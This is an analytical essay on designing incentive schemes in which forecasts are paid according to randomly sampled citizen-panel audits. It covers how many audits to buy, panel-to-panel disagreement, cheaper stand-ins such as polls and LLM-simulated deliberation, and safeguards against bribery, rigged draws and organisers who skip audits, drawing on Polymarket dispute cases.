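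Organisers should also expect cost overruns. A climate assembly in Jersey ended up costing more than three times the initial figure, according to the States Assembly's *Review of Citizens' Panels, Assemblies and Juries* (2022). With an overrun like that, a budget for 20 audits would pay for six.

### Why ever rarer audits look attractive

Suppose a panel costs $200,000. Auditing each of 1,000 questions with probability q then costs $200 million × q on average. If payments are scaled by 1/q, forecasters' expected pay is the same at any q. Cutting the audits from 20 to two therefore saves $3.6 million without weakening a risk-neutral forecaster's incentive to work. By this reasoning, one audit is better than two, and a small chance of holding a single panel is better still.

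Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime has the same implication. In the model, larger fines make up for catching fewer offenders. Catching offenders uses police time, while a fine only moves money from one person to another, so society uses the fewest resources by catching very few offenders and fining them heavily.

One limit on the saving is that an offender cannot pay more than he owns, so the chance of catching him must stay high enough for a fine he can pay to deter him. Similarly, a forecaster's reward cannot exceed what the organiser can afford. A forecaster who needs $250,000 a point to spend a day reading when there are 20 audits would need $5 million a point with one. An organiser that cannot credibly promise more than $250,000 on a single question would therefore need at least 20 audits to get her to do the reading.

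Polinsky and Shavell also showed in 1979 that rare checks with the largest possible fines may no longer be best when people dislike risk. The risk itself then harms everyone who might have to pay, so more checks and smaller fines can be better. If checks are cheap enough, the authority should catch everyone.

The argument is weaker for forecasts because panels are expensive. Suppose a small firm with $1 million and logarithmic utility answers all 1,000 questions for an average of $500 a point, or $395,000 in total. The risk in its pay is as bad for the firm as losing about $150 with 20 audits, or about $3,100 with one. With one audit, the firm also hedges, so its best report for a belief of 0.7 falls to about 0.67. Going from one audit to 20 would add $3.8 million in panel costs, so it would be far cheaper to pay the firm a little more and correct for the hedging.

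The strongest reason to hold more than one or two audits is that the organiser needs to know whether the forecasts are accurate. A single verdict may be enough to keep forecasters working, but the organiser learns almost nothing from it about the other 999 questions.

### Choosing the number of audits

A simple model compares the price of panels with the cost of relying on bad forecasts. Suppose every forecast is 0.7 and all may be off by the same amount, perhaps because forecasters overestimate how much panels like new policies. Before any audits, the organiser thinks this error is typically about 0.1 in either direction. An error of 0.1 costs the organisation $10,000 a question in bad decisions, or $10 million in total, and the cost grows with the square of the error.

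The organiser uses the audits to estimate the shared error and correct all the forecasts. A single verdict has a variance of about 0.21, since 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. After n audits, the average squared error that remains is about

0.21/(n + 21).

The 21 is 0.21 divided by 0.1², and it measures how many verdicts the organiser's prior knowledge is worth. In millions of dollars, the total cost of panels and errors is

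0.2 × n + 210/(n + 21).

One more audit costs 0.2 and saves about 210/(n + 21)². The two are equal when n + 21 is the square root of 1,050, or 32.4, so the organiser should buy about 11 audits.

| Audits | Cost of panels | Cost of remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |
| 11 | $2.2 million | $6.6 million | $8.8 million |
| 20 | $4.0 million | $5.1 million | $9.1 million |
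| 336 | $67.2 million | $0.6 million | $67.8 million |

Twenty audits cost only slightly more than the best number of audits, but 336 would cost far more than it is usually worth to tell two good forecasters apart.

The number of audits worth buying depends heavily on the stakes. If an error of 0.1 cost $2,500 a question instead of $10,000, the organiser would buy no audits for measurement and would need only enough to keep forecasters working. If panels cost $50,000, it would buy about 44. With 10,000 questions at the original prices, it would buy about 81, and the chance that a given question is audited would fall from 1.1% to 0.8%. As the number of questions grows, the organiser should therefore buy more audits but audit a smaller share of the questions.

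### Would another panel agree?

A panel's verdict depends partly on who happens to be in the room. Let a be the average verdict, meaning the share of all possible panels on a question that would endorse the claim. If one of those panels settles the forecast, the expected quadratic penalty for a report of r is

(r − a)² + a(1 − a).

The best report is therefore a, and the second term comes from chance variation in which panel meets. A forecaster who is unsure about a does best to report her average estimate. Zhang and colleagues prove that the quadratic score stays strictly proper for any noisy measurement that is right on average, as long as the audit chance does not depend on the report. If the organiser uses the average verdict of k independent panels, the second term shrinks to a(1 − a)/k and the best report stays the same.

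Two different beliefs can lead to a forecast of 0.7. One forecaster may think that all panels would reach the same verdict but be unsure which, while another may be certain that seven panels in ten would endorse. A single panel cannot show which forecaster is right. If two panels meet on each question, the first forecaster expects them to agree every time and the second expects them to agree 58% of the time.

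In *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records*, Tully, Bozentko and colleagues (2018) ran two juries, each of 17 people from Greater Manchester, through the same three-day programme with the same witnesses. At the end, jurors said which of seven kinds of user should have access to health records. The majorities differed on two kinds, local authorities planning care homes and a private company comparing deaths after surgery at different hospitals. For each of these, 10 of 17 jurors in the first jury would give access, compared with 6 of 17 in the second.

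The two disagreements arose in different ways. Support for the private company rose by five jurors in both juries, but the first jury had started with four more supporters. On local authorities, the first jury started with two fewer supporters than the second and gained six. In the second jury, three jurors changed their minds in each direction. So even two juries with the same opening views might reach different verdicts.

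Van der Veer's team also ran the same jury exercise twice, in Manchester and Coventry. In each of four scenarios, jurors chose among three AI systems, and the more accurate systems explained less. The votes were similar in three scenarios. In the fourth, about recruiting staff, Manchester's jurors split equally among the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose the middle one.

The paired juries therefore reached the same result on 8 of 11 questions. Two panels disagree with probability 2a(1 − a), so half the disagreement rate estimates the average noise from panels, which is about 0.14 here. If that figure is typical, even a forecaster who knew the average verdict on every question would score only about 0.86. Eleven questions from two pairs of juries are weak evidence, though, especially because each jury answered several.

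*Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* tests whether the same jury would decide similar cases in the same way. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) changed participants' pseudonyms so that they would not realise they had deliberated together before. The legal news site JD Supra reports that the experiment had 1,403 participants and 259 trials. Groups were as consistent as individuals, partly because discussion strengthened the majority they started with. This makes a single jury more consistent, but it could also make two juries with different opening majorities disagree more.

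Larger panels are more predictable. Suppose 60% of the public would support a policy after deliberating, and panellists' final votes are independent. A majority would support it in about 80% of juries of 17, 89% of juries of 46 and 97% of assemblies of 85. A forecaster therefore needs to know the size of the panel that will settle the question, because a forecast that is accurate for a large assembly can be overconfident for a small jury.

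### Repeating a question or auditing a new one

Suppose again that every forecast is 0.7 and the organiser wants to know how far off the forecasts are on average. The variance of a verdict is 0.21. If 0.14 of that comes from the luck of the panel, the remaining 0.07 comes from real differences between questions. With n questions and k panels on each, the variance of the average verdict is

(0.07 + 0.14/k)/n.

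Running 20 panels on 20 different questions gives a variance of 0.0105, compared with 0.014 for two panels on each of ten questions. When every panel costs the same, a panel on a new question always provides more information than a second panel on an old one.

But a second panel may be cheaper because it can reuse the first one's briefings and witnesses. Tully and colleagues spent nine months designing and refining their jury's question. If preparing a question costs $120,000 and each panel then costs $80,000, $4 million pays for 20 questions with one panel each or 14 with two. The second plan is very slightly better, with a variance of 0.010.

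Repeating a question makes more sense when the organiser is about to act on the verdict or wants to find out how reliable its panels are. The organiser should decide which questions to repeat before it sees any verdicts. If it held a second panel only after a rejection and accepted an endorsement from either panel, a policy with a 70% chance of endorsement by each panel would pass 91% of the time.

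Giving each panel several questions saves more. If asking five questions doubles the price of a panel to $400,000, four panels give 20 verdicts for $1.6 million. Verdicts from the same people are not independent. For example, Tully and colleagues' first jury was generally more willing than the second to share records for public benefit. If verdicts within a panel have a correlation of 0.2, the 20 verdicts carry as much information as about 11 independent ones. Each independent verdict then costs about $144,000 instead of $200,000.

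Random draws make this harder, because five unrelated questions may need five sets of witnesses. The organiser can instead sort the 1,000 questions into 200 groups of five related ones and draw four groups at random. Every question still has a 2% chance of an audit.

### The case for cheaper judgements

For the price of one panel, an organiser could ask thousands of people for a quick opinion. Some would also train a model to predict what people would conclude if they took longer. In 2018, the research non-profit Ought and researchers at Oxford collected quick and slower judgements on numerical estimates and politicians' claims, and tried to train models to predict the slower ones. Those slower judgements took minutes, whereas a panel takes days.

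*DeliberationBench* provides some of the best evidence for cheap judgements. In its experiment, 4,088 Americans gave their views on policy proposals before and after chatting with an AI model. Chats about the proposals lasted about ten minutes on average. Across the 65 proposals, average opinion tended to shift in the same direction as it had in deliberative polls. There was no such link among people who chatted about travel instead. If each participant earned $4, pay would have totalled about $16,000, or $250 a proposal.

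The chats did not reproduce all the effects of deliberation. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by an average of 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale in the polls, but hardly changed after the chats. Opinions also became slightly more spread out after the chats, whereas deliberation had brought them closer together. An inexpensive judgement like this might therefore predict a simple majority well but be poor at predicting whether a panel would reach a two-thirds majority or a consensus.

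A cheaper process would have been enough for the South Korean nuclear panel, because a poll taken just before its three-day session would have predicted the verdict. Jang and colleagues report that support for resuming construction had already reached 59.3% once participants had seen presentations and study materials, and that it barely moved during the session. These figures exclude undecided participants, whom the session may have helped to take a side.

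### Can language models stand in for the panel?

Simulated panels are even cheaper. In *The Case for Using Generative AI*, Rountree and Gastil favour using AI to simulate deliberation, though they call real mini-publics the "gold standard".

All six simulations of the nuclear panel reached the wrong verdict, and further tests by Jang and colleagues suggest why. When the agents never saw what the others had written, each model's final result changed by at most nine points, so the simulated discussion added little to what the agents could do alone. In every model, an argument also changed fewer minds when it came from another participant than when it had no named source.

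The simulations did better when the researchers gave each agent its real counterpart's answers to the opening survey. Five of the six then ended with a majority for resuming construction, mostly because the agents kept to the side they had been given. The improvement therefore came from the survey of real people.

Simulated people are also more alike than real people are. In a separate test, Jang and colleagues gave survey questions to agents running on GPT-6-sol. Two agents with the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same first and second answers 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real people matched in the same way. If simulated participants are this similar, rerunning a panel with different ones, as Leike suggested, will make the verdict look more certain than it is.

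Wali and Tayyab recommend holding a small real deliberation first and using it to check the model. The organiser can scale down the model's results if it exaggerates how much people change their minds, but should not use it if it moves in the wrong direction on questions about people's identities. One correction may not work for every question, though. GPT-5.1 moved in the opposite direction from real voters on four of five questions about the opposing party, but on only 12 of 47 policy questions.

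When Wali and Tayyab replaced the political briefings with articles on pasta, gardening and chess, the voters simulated by GPT-5.1 and Gemini became less hostile to the other party. Both groups shifted by 0.75 points, over three times the change among real voters after a full deliberation. Scaling down such a shift would correct its size, but it still wouldn't be a response to the arguments.

### When the cheap judgement is biased

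Averaging many quick judgements reduces their random errors but not a systematic difference from what a full panel would decide. Suppose a full panel would endorse a policy with probability 0.7 and a quick online vote would do so with probability 0.5. If the organiser pays a forecaster based on the online vote, she should report 0.5, and a thousand more online votes would only make her surer of that answer.

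A large number of cheap verdicts can still give a better estimate of the overall endorsement rate than a few expensive ones. The standard error is about 0.10 with 20 full panels and close to zero with thousands of online votes, so the votes give the better estimate if their average bias is smaller than 0.10. But the organiser needs full panels to measure that bias. If the two processes disagree on a quarter of questions, detecting a bias of 0.1 would take about 100 questions judged both ways. *DeliberationBench* kept this cost down by using polls that had already taken place, though it had to leave out issues such as immigration where the facts had since changed.

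An organiser could also pay every forecast according to the cheap verdict and use the 20 full panels to make a scaled correction, as it could with a second model's predictions. This removes the bias but may add noise. For a forecaster choosing between reports of 0.7 and 0.6, the variance of the difference in pay rises from 0.425 to about 0.5 if the cheap verdicts disagree with the full panels a quarter of the time. The cheap verdicts reduce the noise only if they match the full panels at least about four times in five, and even the paired juries matched on only 8 of 11 questions.

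It may be better to show forecasters the cheap judgements and base payments only on the results of full panels. A forecaster who sees a poll, a simulation and a set of ten-minute chats then has a reason to work out how far each tends to differ from a full panel, because she loses money if she copies their mistakes.

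## Keeping the draw and the deliberation honest

Multiplying payments by 50 also multiplies what a forecaster can gain by cheating. Someone who reports 0.7 scores 0.91 if the panel endorses and 0.51 if it rejects, so turning a rejection into an endorsement gains her 0.4 points without scaling and 20 with it. The gain is the multiplier times 2r − 1, where r is her report, so confident forecasters have the most to gain. At $250,000 a point, the rate that would pay for a day's reading in the running example, the forecaster who reported 0.7 would gain $100,000 by changing the verdict of panelists who might be paid £75 a day.

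She has much less reason to bribe anyone before the draw. The voting-age question has only a 2% chance of getting a panel, so influence over that panel is worth 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 on average, and its members haven't been chosen yet. A firm that will run all 20 panels is a better target. If it could turn every rejection into an endorsement, a forecaster who reported 0.7 on every question would expect to gain 120, because about six of the 20 panels would otherwise reject.

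The possibility of bribery also distorts forecasts on questions that no panel considers. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of endorsement is 0.7, but expects that she could use bribery to reverse half of all rejections if her questions are audited. The chance that an audited panel endorses is then 0.85, and a proper score rewards her for reporting 0.85. Her forecasts on the 980 unaudited questions are too high by 0.15, even though no one was bribed over those questions. The audits would not reveal the problem, since about 17 of the 20 panels would endorse, as she forecast.

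*Trading On A Rigged Game*, by Chakraborty and Das, models markets in which traders can affect the outcome they bet on, and notes that opening such a market can change how people behave in the process it is meant to predict.

### Disputes on Polymarket

The betting site Polymarket offers plenty of evidence about how people behave when they have bet on a question and can influence the answer. A proposer puts down a deposit and states a market's outcome, which stands unless somebody challenges it. After repeated challenges, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), the process takes two to four days, voters submit sealed votes and reveal them later, and those who vote incorrectly lose tokens. But the winning vote defines the correct answer, as Liu, Yang and colleagues point out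 in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026), so a dishonest majority escapes the penalty.

In March 2025, a Polymarket market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April resolved to yes, although no agreement had been reached. The market had about $7 million in trading. ForkLog relays a report that one large token holder cast 5 million tokens from three accounts, about a quarter of all the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but refused refunds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*.

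*SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, found that the top 13 wallets controlled more than 65% of the votes, enough to pass any result. Many voters also bet. A Wall Street Journal analysis, described in Finance Magnates' *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts and found a voter with a direct stake in about one dispute in five. Barron's (2026) found a much higher share, with voters who had bets on the market in 36 of 50 randomly sampled disputes, and in every case their votes matched their bets. They may still have voted honestly, since someone who believes the answer is no will both bet on no and vote for it. Chat logs seen by DL News are more direct evidence of pressure, because in them a token holder says that prominent bettors often ask for votes that match their bets.

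In these disputes, Polymarket's bettors know exactly which market is going to a vote, and they can buy votes or already own them. A randomly chosen audit panel has no tokens to buy, and most forecasters will never have a question go before one. Most Polymarket disputes also have causes other than manipulation. Liu and colleagues found that more than half of challenges arose because somebody proposed an outcome too early. The disputes are therefore little evidence of how often a panel would give in to pressure, but they are good evidence that people will apply pressure once they know where to.

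### Locking the forecasts and the question

The simplest safeguard is to close forecasting before the draw. If forecasters could revise their reports afterwards, they would work only on the 20 chosen questions, and anyone who had bribed a panel could change her report to match its answer. Forecasters can submit their reports to an independent custodian, or seal them cryptographically and reveal them later, as UMA's voters do with their votes.

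The organiser also has to lock the question, including the panel size, evidence rules and voting deadline, because an organiser who can reword it after seeing the forecasts can change the result without bribing the panel. In June 2026, a $345 million Polymarket bet on peace between the United States and Iran stalled over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent", as Dina reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (2026). In another dispute, over whether the company Strategy had sold bitcoin, a trader who claimed to have lost $500,000 alleged that Polymarket had changed the rules after people had bet and that the voters then had to ratify the change, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*.

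### A draw that nobody can steer

A national lottery can supply the random numbers. The organiser numbers the questions, publishes a formula that turns lottery results into 20 question numbers, and names a lottery draw that will take place after the forecasts close. Anyone can then repeat the calculation.

The organiser must fix the date and formula for the draw in advance, because otherwise it could secretly draw again to keep a panel away from an embarrassing question. If that question has a 1 in 50 chance of being drawn, redrawing once when it comes up cuts its chance of an audit to about 1 in 2,500.

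A market price would be a worse source of random numbers than a lottery, because traders can move it. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) describes research on about 16,000 five-minute Polymarket bets on the price of bitcoin. The researchers found bursts of buying or selling on the Binance exchange in the seconds before bets settled, and estimated that the bets' design had shifted about $1.28 million from ordinary participants to more sophisticated traders.

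A public draw lets would-be bribers see which panels to approach. The organiser can delay this by sealing a secret number before the lottery and putting both that number and the lottery number into the formula. Only people who know the secret can work out which questions will have panels. After the panels vote, the organiser reveals the secret, and everyone can check that it matches the seal. An independent custodian should keep a copy, or an organiser who disliked the draw could claim to have lost the number.

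Hanson gave a related job to an independent "randomness checker", which would approve the outsiders a market could gamble with in an audit lottery. This matters because a rigged lottery would let the outsider win every time. A checker for random audits could hold the secret number and the sealed forecasts, as long as it had no forecasts of its own.

### Protecting the panel

Hanson listed several ways to make judging more trustworthy, including juries of people who had never had a stake in the question, chosen at random from a large population. An organiser can exclude forecasters and their relatives, and choose the jurors only after the question has been drawn. The organiser should also hide the forecasts and the stakes from the jurors, who may defer to a forecast if they know it is 0.9, or vote out of sympathy or spite if they know somebody stands to lose $100,000.

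Larger panels are harder to bribe. If a jury of 17 is about to reject a policy by 9 votes to 8, a briber has to change one vote. If an assembly of 85 is about to reject it by 51 to 34, she has to change nine. If each person she approaches has a 20% chance of reporting her, she has an 80% chance of getting away with one approach but only a 13% chance with nine. Hanson also suggested that judges post large bonds, payable to anyone who uncovers corruption. Ordinary panel members could not afford this, but the firm running the panels could.

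A forecaster can also try to influence the panel legally, by paying for persuasive evidence. Someone familiar with UMA votes told DL News that the trick was to present arguments just as people voted, so that opponents replied too late. A panel can avoid this by closing submissions early and giving both sides time to reply.

Limiting how much each forecaster can earn from one question reduces the reward for all these tactics, but also the reward for working. If the rate is cut from $250,000 to $50,000 a point, someone who reported 0.7 gains $20,000 instead of $100,000 by reversing a rejection, and the expected value of her day's reading falls from $200 to $40. Hanson would limit stakes only on the rare claims where the risk of harm is particularly high.

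If the same total is spread over five forecasters, each has less reason to pay a bribe because each would get only a fifth of the benefit, and the organiser gives up less than by cutting the total. But the five could share the cost of a bribe, or one person could use five names. The large holder in the Ukraine dispute reportedly used three accounts, so any limit per forecaster depends on checking identities.

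### Appealing to a second panel

Hanson proposed "appeals markets" to give judges a reason to be careful. Traders would bet on what a second, independent group would decide about the same question, much later or with a larger budget. After the first judges gave their verdict, part of their fee would be used to buy bets that the second group would agree. If $10,000 went into these bets and the second group reached the opposite verdict, the judges would lose the $10,000. They could sell the bets straight away, but at a loss, and a particularly low price would suggest that traders distrusted the verdict.

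Paying a panel when a second panel agrees with it suits scientific questions with an answer that careful people eventually reach. On a value question, honest panels can disagree. If 70% of all possible panels would endorse a policy, a panel that honestly rejects it has only a 30% chance that a second panel will agree. Its members would earn more by predicting the next panel's decision and voting for that than by deliberating honestly.

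The appeal stage that Liu and colleagues propose for prediction markets has the same limitation. They start from the principle that an attacker should have to risk at least as much as she could gain. If controlling a vote takes 65% of the tokens committed to it, and a false result could earn $650,000, voters need to commit at least $1 million in tokens. They estimated the possible gain from the money still bet on each market, and found that UMA's voters had committed too little in 24 of 3,029 disputed markets.

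Anyone who thought a vote was wrong could pay a deposit and appeal to a trusted reviewer. The reviewer would not reverse the payout but could take tokens from those who had voted for the false answer to compensate the victims. Liu and colleagues assume there is a correct answer for the reviewer to find. For a panel on the voting age, a reviewer can establish that somebody took a bribe or hid evidence, but not that the panel's decision was wrong.

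Appeals against a panel should therefore depend on proof of misconduct. If the reviewer finds misconduct, the organiser can discard the verdict and convene a new panel, whichever side won. Letting losing forecasters demand a second panel without proof would change what everyone is forecasting, because a policy that got another chance after each rejection would pass more often.

Liu and colleagues keep voters' tokens locked during the appeal period so that dishonest voters can't withdraw them first. An organiser can likewise hold back scaled payments for several months, since it may be impossible to recover $100,000 from a forecaster who has already spent it.

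### When the organiser would rather not audit

The organiser has its own reason to cheat. Once careful forecasts have arrived, it has most of what it wanted, and cancelling the audits would save it nearly $8 million. The panels cost $4 million, and at $250,000 a point, the organiser would owe an average of $3.95 million to an honest forecaster who answered every question with 0.7.

Economists call this a problem of commitment. If everyone complies because they expect an audit, the auditor has nothing to find and would rather save the money. But if people foresee this, they stop complying. Khalil (1997), in *Auditing Without Commitment*, studies the best contract when the person in charge cannot promise to audit. The contract must give that person a reason to audit and the other side a reason to comply, and it must tolerate some noncompliance. Khalil finds that audits are more likely under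 this contract than when a binding promise is possible. *Contracting under Ex Post Moral Hazard and Non-Commitment* similarly finds that if an insurer can't commit to checking claims, customers do best by lying some of the time.

Forecasting differs because the organiser may still want audits to measure accuracy. If errors matter enough to justify 11 audits for that purpose, an organiser that had promised 20 would be tempted to hold only 11. If errors matter little, it would be tempted to cancel them all.

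If forecasters think the organiser might cancel all the audits, they still do best to report honestly, but they have less reason to work. With a one in four chance that the panels will meet, the day's reading is worth 0.01 instead of 0.04. Cancelling only some audits is worse. An organiser short of money would want to cancel audits of confident forecasts, which tend to earn more. At a stake of 50, an honest forecast of 0.95 earns 47.6 on average after an audit, while one of 0.5 earns 37.5. Forecasters who expected this would move their reports towards 0.5 to keep their audits.

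The organiser can remove much of the temptation by having someone else run the panels. *Delegation as Commitment* (Mookherjee, 1989) shows that a government that hands its income tax audit policy to a manager with a simple incentive scheme can do as well as if it had bound itself to a policy. In forecasting, the manager could be a trustee who earns a fee for each completed panel. The trustee must be hard to corrupt. *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment* (Khalil and Lawarree, 2006) shows that an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can be useless, even with very stiff penalties for fraud.

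Controlling when the organiser sees the forecasts can also help. *Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017) studies contracts in which people report to a mediator, who keeps the reports from the person deciding whether to audit. A trustee could similarly withhold the forecasts from the organiser until the panels had voted. The organiser would have to wait for the forecasts and could not get them by cancelling.

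Repeated rounds give an organiser another incentive to keep its promise, since it will want good forecasts in later years. Achim and Knoepfle (2024) show that an ongoing relationship can keep inspections going even when the inspector already knows what they will find. The organiser's incentive disappears in a final round, or when it expects to run out of money.

### Paying before the forecasts arrive

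Prepayment is a more reliable safeguard than reputation. Before forecasting begins, the organiser gives the trustee enough money for 20 panels, with an allowance for overruns. The trustee may spend it only on the panels. Any money left over because a panel did not meet goes to an unrelated charity, so the organiser saves no money by cancelling a panel.

The trustee also needs a reserve for the forecasters' pay. With exactly 20 audits at $250,000 a point, one forecaster can earn at most $5 million, about 27% more than the $3.95 million an honest forecaster would average if she reported 0.7 on every question. If the organiser instead drew each question separately with a 2% chance, it might have to pay for many more than 20 audits. A reserve for 35 audits, or $8.75 million per forecaster, would still leave a slightly less than one in a thousand chance of a shortfall. The trustee would also need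 money for the extra panels.

Questions with very small audit chances need especially large reserves. At a basic rate of $5,000 a point, a question with an audit chance of 0.002 has a multiplier of 500 and could cost $2.5 million by itself. An organiser that can't set aside that much should raise the audit chance or lower the basic rate, because forecasters who expect it to default have little reason to care about the advertised prize.

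If unspent pay goes back to the organiser, the organiser profits when forecasters do badly. A rejection after a forecast of 0.7 would save the organiser the $100,000 that the forecaster loses. The trustee should therefore send this money elsewhere too, and someone other than the organiser should run the panels.

### Many small questions or a few large payments

Buterin has argued that sampling from many small questions weakens the motive for bribery. This is true of people who care about the decisions themselves. If one panel settles a policy worth $1 million to a company, the company might pay a great deal to influence it. If the policy is split into 1,000 questions, each panel controls a decision worth only $1,000. But scaled payments strengthen forecasters' motive for bribery, because each verdict then determines more of a forecaster's pay.

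Suppose the organiser always holds 20 panels, and the company also enters forecasts of 0.7. The table shows what the company gains by turning one rejection into an endorsement.

| Questions | From the decision | From forecasts at a fixed $5,000 a point | From forecasts at $100 a point, multiplied by 1/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $50,000 | $2,000 | $40 |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 10,000 | $100 | $2,000 | $20,000 |

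With a fixed rate per audited point, adding questions always weakens the motive for bribery, but never below the gain from forecasting. With scaling, adding questions weakens the motive only until there are roughly 700, when the company's total gain in this example reaches its minimum of about $2,800. After that, each extra question adds more to the gain from forecasting than it takes away from the gain on the decision. Buterin's argument therefore works best when the decisions are valuable and the forecasters' pay is modest, or when the people who care about the decisions cannot enter forecasts.

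Different people must also judge different questions. If Doug moderates every sampled post, a scammer knows in advance whom to bribe and could influence every decision with one bribe.

Splitting up the decisions does less to deter bribery if the organiser uses the verdicts to correct the other forecasts. Suppose the organiser uses 20 verdicts to estimate an error shared by all 1,000 forecasts, and gives its prior knowledge the weight of 21 verdicts. Reversing one verdict then moves every forecast by 1/41, or about 2.4 percentage points. If each point is worth 1% of a decision's value to the company, the change in the other forecasts is worth about $24,000, compared with $1,000 for the question the panel considered. An organiser worried about bribery could leave the published forecasts uncorrected, but any error they shared would remain.
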